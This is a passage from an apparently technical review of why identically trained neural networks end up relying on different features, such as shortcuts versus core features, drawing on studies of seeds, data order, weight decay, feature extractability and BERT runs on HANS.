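Hermann and colleagues also use the NTK, and prove that a feature's availability causes no bias in linear networks, though it does in networks with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind. This is compatible with Lim and colleagues' result for linear networks because the two results concern different causes. Lim and colleagues' formula gives the effect of how many examples each cluster contains, whereas Hermann and colleagues' proof concerns how sensitive the kernel is to a feature's availability. A linear network could therefore favour a shortcut because most examples contain it, yet have no extra preference for features that are easier to extract.

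Neither analysis predicts differences between runs. For an infinitely wide network, the NTK is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. The initial output can still vary, but Lim and colleagues set it to zero, so their solution depends only on the data and the architecture. Real networks have finite width, so their kernels vary with the seed.

### A disputed role for weight decay

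A further proposal concerns the size of the weights. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, suggest that shortcut solutions have larger weights than solutions based on the core feature. By shrinking the weights, weight decay would then slowly move a network from one to the other. They predict that the delay is proportional to

(1 / rate of shrinkage) × ln(V_shortcut / V_core),

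where each V is the sum of the squared weights in that kind of solution. With too little weight decay, the network should keep the shortcut, and with too much, it should fail to learn.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper is inconsistent about whether shortcut solutions have larger or smaller weights, and smaller weights would reverse the effect of weight decay. In its main experiment, CIFAR-10 images had coloured borders that usually matched the class. Accuracy on images without borders was 58% to 69% with weak weight decay and 55% to 58% with intermediate values, so the predicted improvement did not appear. However, a ResNet-18 did best at the intermediate value, reaching 78.1%, compared with 73.9% and 74.7% at the values on either side. The delay did not follow the predicted relation to weight decay on CIFAR-10, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 7% and 9% regardless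 of weight decay.

The repeated runs are more useful here than the theory. Four seeds in the main CIFAR-10 experiment averaged 58.5% accuracy on images without borders, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. Three seeds on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 8.2 ± 0.7%, and independent errors could produce a spread of up to 1.1 points there. So the runs differed on CIFAR-10, where the network partly learned the core feature, but showed no sign of differing on Waterbirds, where it almost always failed on the worst group. However, the images without borders do not put the shortcut in conflict with the core feature, so some CIFAR-10 runs may have been better at recognising objects rather than less reliant on the shortcut.

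Truong and Truong's formula would predict little variation between runs in any case, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. Raising that ratio from 10 to 11 lengthens the delay by only about 4%.

### A race between two features

None of these papers calculates how often identically trained runs should end up with different features. A toy model, which is not taken from any of them, gives a rough answer. It modifies the two-weight model of the first section so that each feature's weight u is the product of two smaller weights in successive layers:

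score = u_core × core + u_shortcut × shortcut.

The slope of the loss in each of the smaller weights is proportional to the other. A larger u therefore grows faster, and while both features have little effect on the score,

u(t) = u(0) exp(at).

The growth rate a combines predictivity and availability. If a feature takes the values +k and −k, has predictivity ρ, and starts with two equal positive weights, the logistic loss gives

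a = k(2ρ − 1).

A core feature with k = 1 that always matches the label has a growth rate of 1. A shortcut that matches the label only 95% of the time, but whose k is a third larger, has a growth rate of 1.2. The shortcut grows faster, even though it is less predictive, because it is more available.

Now let the first weight to reach 1 win, on the assumption that gradient starvation then stops the other. A feature needs a time of ln(1/u(0))/a to get there. Let ln(1/u(0)) vary between runs, independently for the two features, with a normal distribution of mean 7 and standard deviation 1. A typical weight then starts at about 0.0009, and about two thirds of starting weights are within a factor of 2.7 of that. If r is the shortcut's growth rate divided by the core feature's,

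probability that the shortcut wins = Φ(7(r − 1) / √(1 + r²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last column of the table assumes that the winning feature decides every conflict example, so that each run scores either 0% or 100%.

| Shortcut's growth rate relative to the core feature's | Runs in which the shortcut wins | Standard deviation of conflict accuracy between runs |
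|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50 points |
| 1.1 | 68% | 47 points |
| 1.2 | 81% | 39 points |
| 1.5 | 97% | 16 points |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 3 points |

Runs vary most near a tie. At a ratio of 1.2, runs clearly favor the shortcut, yet almost one in five uses the core feature. At 2.0, 100 out of 100 runs would probably use the shortcut. Runs can therefore share a preference and still differ widely, as long as the preference is moderate. Shah and colleagues' datasets would belong near the bottom of the table.

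The seed also matters less if all weights start smaller, because the difference in growth rates has longer to take effect. With a mean of 14 instead of 7 and the same standard deviation, the shortcut wins in 96% of runs instead of 81% at a growth-rate ratio of 1.2.

A head start has much the same effect as a higher growth rate. Suppose both features grow equally fast, but the shortcut starts √d times larger, where d is the number of entries per input. This is roughly the advantage in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 entries, the shortcut starts 10 times larger and wins in about 95% of runs. With 10,000 entries, it starts 100 times larger and wins in more than 99.9%. A theorem about very large d can therefore predict the same outcome in every run, while runs of smaller networks still differ.

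### Where real networks depart from the race

Real networks have many hidden units, which average out much of the random variation in their starting weights. Suppose each feature's weight is the average over 100 units that start independently and grow at the same rate. The standard deviation of the weight's logarithm then falls from 1 to about 0.13. Each feature still wins half of the time when their growth rates are equal, but a growth-rate advantage of about 2.5% gives the shortcut as many wins as a 20% advantage did before. In wide networks trained from scratch, differences in initial weights should therefore matter only when two features are very closely matched.

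Fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint share much of the initialization that the race explanation treats as random. Pretraining could have left two features nearly tied, or given one a lead that changing the fine-tuning seed is unlikely to reverse. This would fit the BERT results, where every run failed on passives but runs differed widely on swapped subjects and objects. But this is an after-the-fact explanation, and nobody has measured the growth rates of these features.

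Actual outcomes are also less clear-cut than the race would produce. The BERT runs scored between 5% and 55% on the lexical-overlap conflict pairs, rather than 0% or 100%, partly because gradient starvation slows learning of the losing feature without stopping it. When a weight of 1 has raised an example's score to 1, the example still has more than half of its original influence.

In the toy model, if both features predict the label perfectly and grow at the same rate, the ratio of their weights stays constant. In half of runs, the larger final weight would be less than 2.6 times the smaller. Such a model relies on both features, although the stronger one decides every simple conflict between them. If one feature were weaker in some images, the model's answers would vary from image to image, and accuracy could fall anywhere between the extremes. A language task like MNLI also involves many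 features, some of which help only with certain kinds of sentence.

Even after a network has learned the shortcut first, training examples that contradict the shortcut can shift the network toward the core feature, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Whether this shift happens before training ends depends on the number of these exceptions and the length of training. If there are no exceptions, as in the 100% version of Waterbirds, the shortcut fits every training example, so the training data don't push the network away from it.

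Finally, only the initial weights are random in the race, so they determine the winner. In real training, each batch is also a random sample of examples, and a few batches with unusually many exceptions could help the core feature early on, when a small lead matters most. Two runs with the same initial weights could therefore end up relying on different features.

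## Which source of randomness makes the difference?

One seed usually fixes the initial weights, the order of examples and the augmentation together, so when runs with different seeds differ, researchers can't tell which of the three caused it. To separate the sources, they give each one its own seed and train many times, changing one seed and holding the others fixed. No seed controls how rounding on a graphics processor varies between runs, so they either allow this variation or switch it off.

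Comparing the resulting spreads can mislead. Suppose a researcher trains with every combination of several sets of initial weights i and several data orders j. Each score can be written as

score(i, j) = average + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the advantage that initial weights i have under any order, bⱼ is the advantage that order j has with any initial weights, and cᵢⱼ is the effect specific to their combination, called the interaction. The total variance is the sum of the variances of a, b and c. Changing only the order removes the variance of a but leaves those of b and c. If the interaction is by far the largest term, changing either source alone gives nearly the full spread, so each looks like the main cause.

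### A grid of 2,100 BERT runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained such a grid by fine-tuning BERT-large on three small language tasks with every combination of 25 output-layer initialisations and 25 data orders. On a larger task, SST, they combined 15 of each. The output layer contains only 0.0006% of the model's weights.

The table gives the standard deviation of validation scores, where a perfect score is 1. The last column is the interaction's share of the variance, estimated from the other three columns.

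| Task | All runs | Output layer fixed | Data order fixed | Estimated share from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 84% |
| RTE (inference) | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 86% |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 68% |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 73% |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two sources contribute comparably. The last column, which is not in their paper, suggests that neither contributes much by itself, so knowing only a run's initial weights or only its data order does little to help predict how well it will do. However, because each combination was run only once, the interaction also includes any randomness that the two seeds did not control, such as rounding.

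Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task. That test is too lenient, because they picked the two extremes out of 15 or 25 seeds before comparing them. Only two of the eight comparisons, initial weights on MRPC and data order on SST, remain below p = 0.05 after correcting for the number of possible pairs. However, one initialisation ranked among the top three on all four tasks, so it may have a small lasting advantage.

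The scores measure ordinary performance, not reliance on a shortcut. On the three small tasks, some runs also failed to learn and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. Much of the spread on those tasks comes from failed training rather than from successful runs using different features.

### One bit is enough

In 2021, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that still makes runs differ. For each source of randomness, they trained a 14-layer ResNet 100 times on CIFAR-10. In another 100 runs, they fixed every source and changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, typically less than a billionth.

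| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources had separate effects that added up, varying them all would give a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.26 points, hardly more than any one source produced alone. Jordan later replicated the finding that a tiny change is enough to make runs differ.

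In one example, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training both had about 90% accuracy again, but they were different models. Linear models did not show this instability, and one-bit changes left all their test predictions the same. Their loss has a single lowest value that training approaches from any start. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make training unstable again.

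Two sources of randomness could produce equal spreads in accuracy but have unequal effects on reliance on a shortcut. Jordan's formula from the second section predicts a spread of at most 0.23 points for independent errors when two runs disagree on 10.7% of 10,000 images, and all the observed spreads are close to that. Once two runs have diverged enough to make separate errors on ambiguous images, the test set determines the spread, whatever caused the divergence. Summers and Dinneen also compared the networks' activations and found similar diversity for each source, but only on ordinary images.

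### Hardware and small groups

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared seeded randomness with rounding differences caused by hardware and software. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 14.7% of ImageNet images when all seeds were fixed and only rounding varied, and on 14.9% when the seeds varied and the computation was deterministic.

Another of their experiments shows that the effects of data order and rounding are hard to separate. They trained ten small networks on a TPU, a Google processor designed to give the same result every time, varying only the order of the examples. In one version, each batch contained all 50,000 training images, so the order could not affect the exact sum of the gradients, only how the computer rounded it. The trained networks still made different predictions.

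Zhuang and colleagues argue that randomness harms some parts of the data far more than others. In CelebA, when both seeds and rounding varied, the false negative rate for men had a standard deviation 4.6 times that for the whole dataset. Their counts of positive examples (1,387 men and 22,880 women) match those for blond hair, so the false negatives among men are blond men whom the model labels as not blond. This is the conflict group from the Waterbirds section, so the result bears directly on shortcuts.

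However, small groups give noisier estimates. If the test set has the same proportions and all groups are equally hard, independent errors alone would make the spread for men √(24,267 / 1,387) ≈ 4.2 times as large as the overall spread. The observed ratio was 4.6, only slightly higher. For people labelled old, accuracy varied 3.3 times as much as overall, and group size would explain a factor of 2.1. The excess could be real, but with only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter.

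### When data order dominates

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found one source that clearly outweighed another. Their main task was to predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and they trained it for 300 passes through the data. They measured fairness between men and women by average odds:

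average odds = ½ × (gap in true positive rate + gap in false positive rate).

The researchers trained 50 networks with different initial weights and the same sequence of data orders, and another 50 with the same initial weights and different data orders. After each pass through the data from the 100th to the 300th, they recorded average odds, where zero means that the model makes each kind of error equally often for both groups. They then correlated these series between runs.

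Networks that started from different weights but saw the data in the same order became fairer and less fair at the same moments, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the networks started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders, the average correlation was 0.04. The pattern was the same on a second census task (0.89 and 0.01) and on smile prediction in CelebA (0.92 and 0.01).

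To find out which part of the data order mattered, Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 checkpoints with different histories on the same further batches. The checkpoints' fairness scores converged within 200 batches, less than a fifth of one pass through the training data. The researchers could also change each group's accuracy in a single pass by moving chosen examples to the end of it, without adding or removing any. The most recent batches therefore determined fairness almost regardless of the earlier ones.

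This is good evidence about fairness in small networks, but weaker about shortcuts. A gap between men and women can widen because recent batches made the model more likely to output "yes" for everyone, even if it still uses the same features. In the CelebA experiment, a frozen pretrained ResNet-50 supplied the features, so training could only change how the small network combined them. The effect of the last batches would probably be weaker in training that lowers the learning rate towards zero, as Summers and Dinneen's did.

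### How both findings can hold

Starting weights made almost no difference to Ganesh and colleagues' fairness scores, while changing one bit of one weight was enough to produce a different model in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. A simple equation shows how both can happen. Let δ be the difference between two runs in some quantity, such as average odds, and suppose that at each training step

new δ = k × δ + e,

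where e is the difference that the step's batches introduce. It is zero if both runs receive the same batches.

If k is below 1, each training step shrinks existing differences between runs. With k = 0.98, only about 2% of an initial difference remains after 200 steps. Different batches keep adding new differences, and the last 50 steps account for about 87% of the variance. Data order then dominates, as in Ganesh and colleagues' results.

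If k is above 1, training amplifies existing differences. With k = 1.02, an initial difference grows about 52-fold in 200 steps. A small early difference can then become a large one, and it matters little whether it came from a new initialisation, a new data order or a rounding error. Data order may still be the main source in practice, for example when all runs start from the same pretrained weights.

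Within the same training setup, k could be above 1 for one quantity and below 1 for another. For example, two networks might make different predictions for many individual people while the latest batches push both towards the same gap between groups.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence that amplification depends on timing. They copied a network during training, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both on identical batches with no other randomness. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a loss barrier between the finished networks. The same change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks differed in what they computed. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so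 the equation above is only a rough guide.

Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and still got nearly the full spread in accuracy. But they introduced new randomness at every step after that, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change. The two studies also used different measures, and models in the same basin can still disagree on many examples.

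Pretraining usually made networks far more stable, but not always. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two inference tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers. This result makes BERT's large spread on HANS less surprising, though Kwok and colleagues did not test for shortcut use.

The evidence on pretraining is still thin. Van der Wal and colleagues' PolyPythias runs change initial weights and data order together. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also examined versions that change only one of them. It tracked which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage. The broad pattern was stable in both cases, and data order seemed to matter somewhat more than initial weights.

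### Does data order decide which solution a run finds?

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing which rule a network learns. They fine-tuned CLIP models to decide whether two objects in an image were identical, then tested the models on three other kinds of object, from handwritten characters to photographs. All runs began from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers state that only the batching of the data varied between runs.

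For two of the eight combinations of CLIP model and training set, runs with different seeds split into distinct groups on all three tests. A vision transformer trained on outlines of random shapes scored nearly 100% with four seeds and much lower with the fifth. A ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters scored above 80% with three seeds and much lower with the other two. Each test had 6,400 images, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 points, which is too small to explain the gaps. However, five seeds are too few to estimate how often a run fails. If one run in five fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 72%.

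Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the order of examples can determine whether a model finds the general solution. In their experiment, a new order was enough to change the outcome, but they did not try changing the initial weights with the order fixed, so the results do not show that order has a special role. The experiment also tests an abstract relation rather than a named shortcut. The runs that failed must have learned something specific to their training images, but the tests do not identify what.

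Experiments that measure a specific shortcut rarely separate the sources of randomness. McCoy and colleagues varied the output layer's initial weights and the data order together in their 100 BERT runs. D'Amour and colleagues separated pretraining from fine-tuning and attributed variation on HANS to both, but did not separate the sources within either stage. Ritter and colleagues varied the initial weights in their test of shape bias, but did not include matching runs that varied only the data order.

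In Zhou, Nie and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best checkpoint from each BERT run barely reduced the spread on HANS, so differences in how much the runs rely on word overlap may be lasting rather than an effect of the latest batches. Dodge and colleagues trained models on a grid of output-layer initializations and data orders. Repeating this with MNLI as the training data and scoring the models on the HANS conflict pairs would show how much of the 12-point spread comes from the initialization, the data order and their interaction. Training each combination twice would also separate the interaction from the effect of rounding.

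## What predicts which feature a run will rely on?

Tracing a difference between runs to their initial weights or data order explains it only after the fact. A forecast has to use something researchers can measure without stress-testing the finished model. It could estimate how often runs of the same recipe (the shared code, data and settings) rely on the shortcut, or predict whether a particular run will.

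It is possible to predict how often runs will rely on a shortcut without being able to predict which ones will. Suppose 90% of one training recipe's runs rely on the shortcut and 10% of another's do. In an equal mixture of runs from both, the recipe explains 64% of the variance in whether a run relies on the shortcut, but it explains none of the variance among runs of the same recipe.

### Two grammar rules that fit the same questions

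The clearest evidence on how likely a run is to rely on each feature comes from small language models that learn grammar. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained decoders from random weights to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

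The two rules produce the same question for every sentence in the training set and the ordinary test set. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On a stress test made of such sentences, a model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one. These models write sentences instead of choosing labels, but the linear rule is a shortcut, as word overlap is in MNLI.

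The models could also learn a second task, copying a statement unchanged. Copied statements can contain structures that would reveal the right rule if they appeared in questions. The important structure is center embedding, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does above. In right-branching sentences, the extra clause comes at the end.

Qin and colleagues trained 50 seeds on each of three training sets. All the models scored 100% on the ordinary test. With questions alone, or with questions and right-branching statements to copy, no run learned the hierarchical rule. With center-embedded statements to copy, the runs strongly favoured it. (No successes in 50 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.)

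None of the copied statements contradicts the linear rule, because the models never turn them into questions. The two rules remain equally predictive for the question task, yet the odds of a run learning each one change completely. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to predict every next word, including the words of the statement. To predict the verb after an embedded clause, a model must keep track of a subject several words back, which is more efficient with a tree structure than with word order. Center embedding therefore probably makes sentence structure more available, in the sense used in the previous sections.

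A second task gave similar results. The models had to put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense, where the verb should agree with "zebra" and not with the nearest noun, "peacocks". When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most runs scored below chance on right-branching sentences where the two nouns differed in number. At 50%, most runs succeeded on both types.

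### When do runs split?

Qin and colleagues then mixed the two types of copied statement in five different proportions, again with 50 seeds each. To measure how steadily a run developed, they tested it every 2,000 steps and calculated its total variation:

total variation = average of |accuracy at a checkpoint − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|.

Training lasted 300,000 steps, so a run that climbs from 0% to 100% without falling back has a total variation of about 0.7 points. A run whose accuracy moves up or down by 20 points at every checkpoint has a total variation of 20 points.

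Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. The mixture affected how many runs became stable and which rule they followed. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, some stable runs followed one rule and some followed the other. Unstable runs ended in between. Training loss and ordinary accuracy were steady and similar in all runs, so a developer watching only those would not have noticed these differences.

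Part of the link between stability and extreme scores comes from the measure itself, since a run that follows one rule throughout should not fluctuate. Qin and colleagues also say the two groups are clearly separate only if they leave out the unstable runs.

The variety of sentences mattered as well as their type. The researchers kept the number of center-embedded statements fixed and varied the number of different syntax trees (patterns of sentence structure) among them. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, runs were unstable and their results differed. With 50 or more, the models reliably followed the hierarchical rule.

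The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, except that the runs in the last stage agreed on the linear rule. More varied data therefore made runs more alike, but not necessarily better. This evidence comes from artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that it may not apply to larger models or models that learn many tasks.

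### Model size and the share of runs in each peak

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of different sizes on the question task, with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many steps. In one comparison, 90% of the copied statements were center-embedded. Scores on the stress test for three-layer models formed a single peak at around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, following the right rule everywhere, but some scored 0%, following the wrong rule everywhere, which no three-layer run did.

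Average accuracy doesn't show this kind of split. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of center-embedded statements to 10%, mean accuracy rose from near 0% to 80%, but individual runs scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements were center-embedded, some runs followed the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their sentences may not have been varied enough.

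A developer who trains with only a few seeds can easily miss the less common outcome. If one run in ten follows the shortcut, three runs will all avoid it 73% of the time, and the developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one that follows it.

The paper also describes splits that do not involve shortcuts. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Among models with at least three layers, some runs formed a separate, successful group, and the share of runs in that group grew gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could mistake this gradual rise in the probability of success for a sudden jump in ability.

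In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained decoder with half a billion weights. They then continued training it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, 80 times per mixture. When 5% of the data were questions, most runs scored near 0% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. At 10%, some runs scored near 0% and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all runs scored around the guessing level or better. All runs of a version with three times as many weights reached that level at 10%.

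The split also appeared in the loss, so it is not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. But the lower-scoring group had failed to learn the answer format. The experiment shows that pretrained decoders can split into groups by seed alone, though not that the groups differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. It also reset whole layers, which disturbs a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

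The 100 BERT runs do not fit this two-peak pattern well. On the lexical-overlap conflict pairs in HANS, some runs followed word overlap almost every time, but none came close to using syntax consistently.

### How easily can a network extract each feature?

Training dozens of runs to estimate how likely a run is to rely on a shortcut takes a lot of compute. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether two simpler measurements could predict this likelihood. One is the share of training examples in which the shortcut appears without the core feature, and so points to the wrong label. The other is how easily a network can extract each feature.

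They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender divides the examples into blocks, trains a classifier on the blocks already sent, and uses its predictions to encode the labels in the next block. Encoding a label takes almost no bits if the classifier confidently predicts it, and many if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. A feature that a network learns quickly and accurately therefore has a low MDL.

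In a test on artificial data, each input was a list of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The table gives the MDL, in thousands of bits, of four alternative core features. The shortcut's MDL was about 0.4.

| Core feature | MDL |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The list begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
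| The first number equals the last | 397.64 |

Guessing 200,000 labels would take 200,000 bits. Two of the features took more because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network stopped making errors once just 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. It kept making errors even with a large share of such examples when the core feature was a match between the first and last numbers. The number of exceptions needed to overcome a shortcut therefore depends heavily on the core feature, which may be why about 11% was not enough for the word-overlap rule in MNLI. BERT's activations contain information about who did what to whom, which other researchers recovered with over 90% accuracy, but that information can still be harder to use than word overlap.

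Lovering and colleagues repeated the test by having BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two other models recognise grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 datasets, the core feature was subject-verb agreement and the shortcut was sentence length. They report statistically significant correlations between the two measurements and the models' use of the core feature. On a web page about the paper, they say they have not shown that the relationship is causal, and suggest training a model on an intermediate task before fine-tuning to make a feature more extractable. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models that learn from rewards.

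Measuring MDL means training classifiers on each feature separately, so the method only works when researchers already know the shortcut and can label it. Lovering and colleagues also averaged the MDL figures in the table over three seeds, so the figures describe the training setup as a whole rather than any single run.

Measuring a network before any training takes even less computation. In experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, described in a later paper by Hermann and colleagues, networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive image features was easier to decode from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that untrained networks can show, with little computation, which features a model might use. Since every seed gives a different untrained network, the same measurement could in principle predict single runs too. Testing this would mean decoding both features from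 each run's untrained network and comparing the results with what the run later relied on.

### One strength score per feature

In an informal set of experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, researchers gave each of 37 text features, such as language, tone and whether the text contains code, a single strength score. They trained classifiers on data in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. In one training set, all the code came with Spanish text and all the prose was in English. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it relied on.

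The scores work like chess ratings, and the difference between two features' scores predicts how strongly a model will favor one over the other. To test this, the researchers left out one pair of features, calculated the scores from all the other pairs, and predicted which feature in the missing pair the model would favor. For fine-tuned models, they were right 92.4% of the time. The rankings were also similar in four other language models.

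This success rate is impressive, but it is again for predictions about recipes. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model relied on. In about 40% of such runs, the model used neither feature and gave nearly every input the same label. For some pairs, the feature the model relied on also depended on which values went together in training, such as whether a confident tone came with happy text and a hesitant tone with sad text, or the other way round. Language models wrote and labelled most of the passages, and the researchers did not review the code in detail, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

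### Difficulty and disagreement in images

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) compared features by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they classified the image using the labels of the 29 training images with the most similar activations. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification stops changing. A low average depth indicates an easy dataset.

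They then joined pairs of images, with the core feature at the bottom and the shortcut on top, and trained a ResNet-18 four times on each combination. Each half predicted the label perfectly. The table gives accuracy with the shortcut blanked out, so a model that relies only on the shortcut scores about 50%. The third column is the core feature's average depth minus the shortcut's, calculated from their published averages.

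| Shortcut | Core feature | Difference in depth | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane or car | Handwritten digit | −4.6 | 99.5 ± 0.66% |
| Plane or car | Coat or dress | −2.9 | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| Plane or car | Japanese character | −1.8 | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| Japanese character, with a white patch marking one class | Handwritten digit | +1.1 | 68.78 ± 20.03% |
| Handwritten digit | Coat or dress | +1.7 | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
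| Handwritten digit | Japanese character | +2.8 | 50.48 ± 2.64% |

The runs agreed closely when the core feature was easier, and fairly closely when the shortcut was much easier. They differed widely only for the pair with the smallest difference in depth. Murali and colleagues conclude that when two features are similarly difficult, different initialisations lead runs to rely on different features. The race between two features described in the simplicity-bias section also predicts that runs vary most near a tie.

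A spread of 20 points is far more than noise, since independent errors on even 1,000 test images would give a spread of at most 1.5 points. With only four runs, though, the size of the spread is very uncertain. The runs averaged 69%. If each had relied on only one half, each would have scored near 50% or near 100%, and the closest possible averages would be about 62% and 75%, so at least one run probably relied on both halves.

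Depth is also only a rough guide to when runs will rely on different features. Nearly every run relied on the shortcut when the difference in depth was 1.7 layers, but not when it was 1.1, and six combinations are too few to locate a threshold between them.

### Does ordinary accuracy identify the better run?

In-distribution accuracy is the easiest figure to obtain for telling runs apart, and *Accuracy on the Line* gives some reason to hope it is informative. Across many models, the paper found strong correlations between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlations held across architectures, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, but were weaker for Camelyon17 and for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images.

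Ordinary accuracy can correlate strongly with accuracy under shift across different models but barely at all across identically trained runs. Suppose that accuracy under shift rises by one point for every point of ordinary accuracy, and that other influences add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the models' ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.995. If they are runs of one recipe and the standard deviation is 0.1 points, the correlation is only about 0.10. The relationship is the same in both cases, but runs of one recipe differ too little in ordinary accuracy for it to predict much of the difference in their accuracy under shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT runs, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so a run's rank on one explained less than 1% of the variance in rank on the other.

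Higher accuracy in distribution can be a sign that a run relies more on the shortcut. In the structural example of the first section, following the shortcut raises accuracy in distribution and lowers it in the new setting. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a similar result for linear regression, where adding a spurious feature lowers the loss in distribution but raises it under a large enough shift.

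They looked for this pattern in Camelyon17, where models classify tissue from an unseen hospital. They took ten networks that the *WILDS* researchers had trained with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, more passes raised accuracy slightly at the training hospitals and lowered it at the test hospital. The seed for the last layer made little difference.

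This pattern can help a developer decide when to stop training, but not which run to choose. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, so ordinary accuracy did not help distinguish between identically trained runs. This is consistent with the *WILDS* results.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because they compared models trained for a fixed time or selected for high ordinary accuracy. They found some inverse correlation in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. For each run on Waterbirds and on a set of arXiv papers, they compared the checkpoint with the highest ordinary accuracy to the one with the highest accuracy under shift, and described a clear trade-off. Part of that trade-off comes from how they selected the checkpoints,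 because the first checkpoint can't have lower ordinary accuracy than the second, or higher accuracy under shift. Even random fluctuations would therefore look like a trade-off. The Camelyon17 result doesn't have this problem, because it shows a trend over successive passes.

They also list McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs as a related case, but those runs are an example of underspecification, not an inverse correlation.

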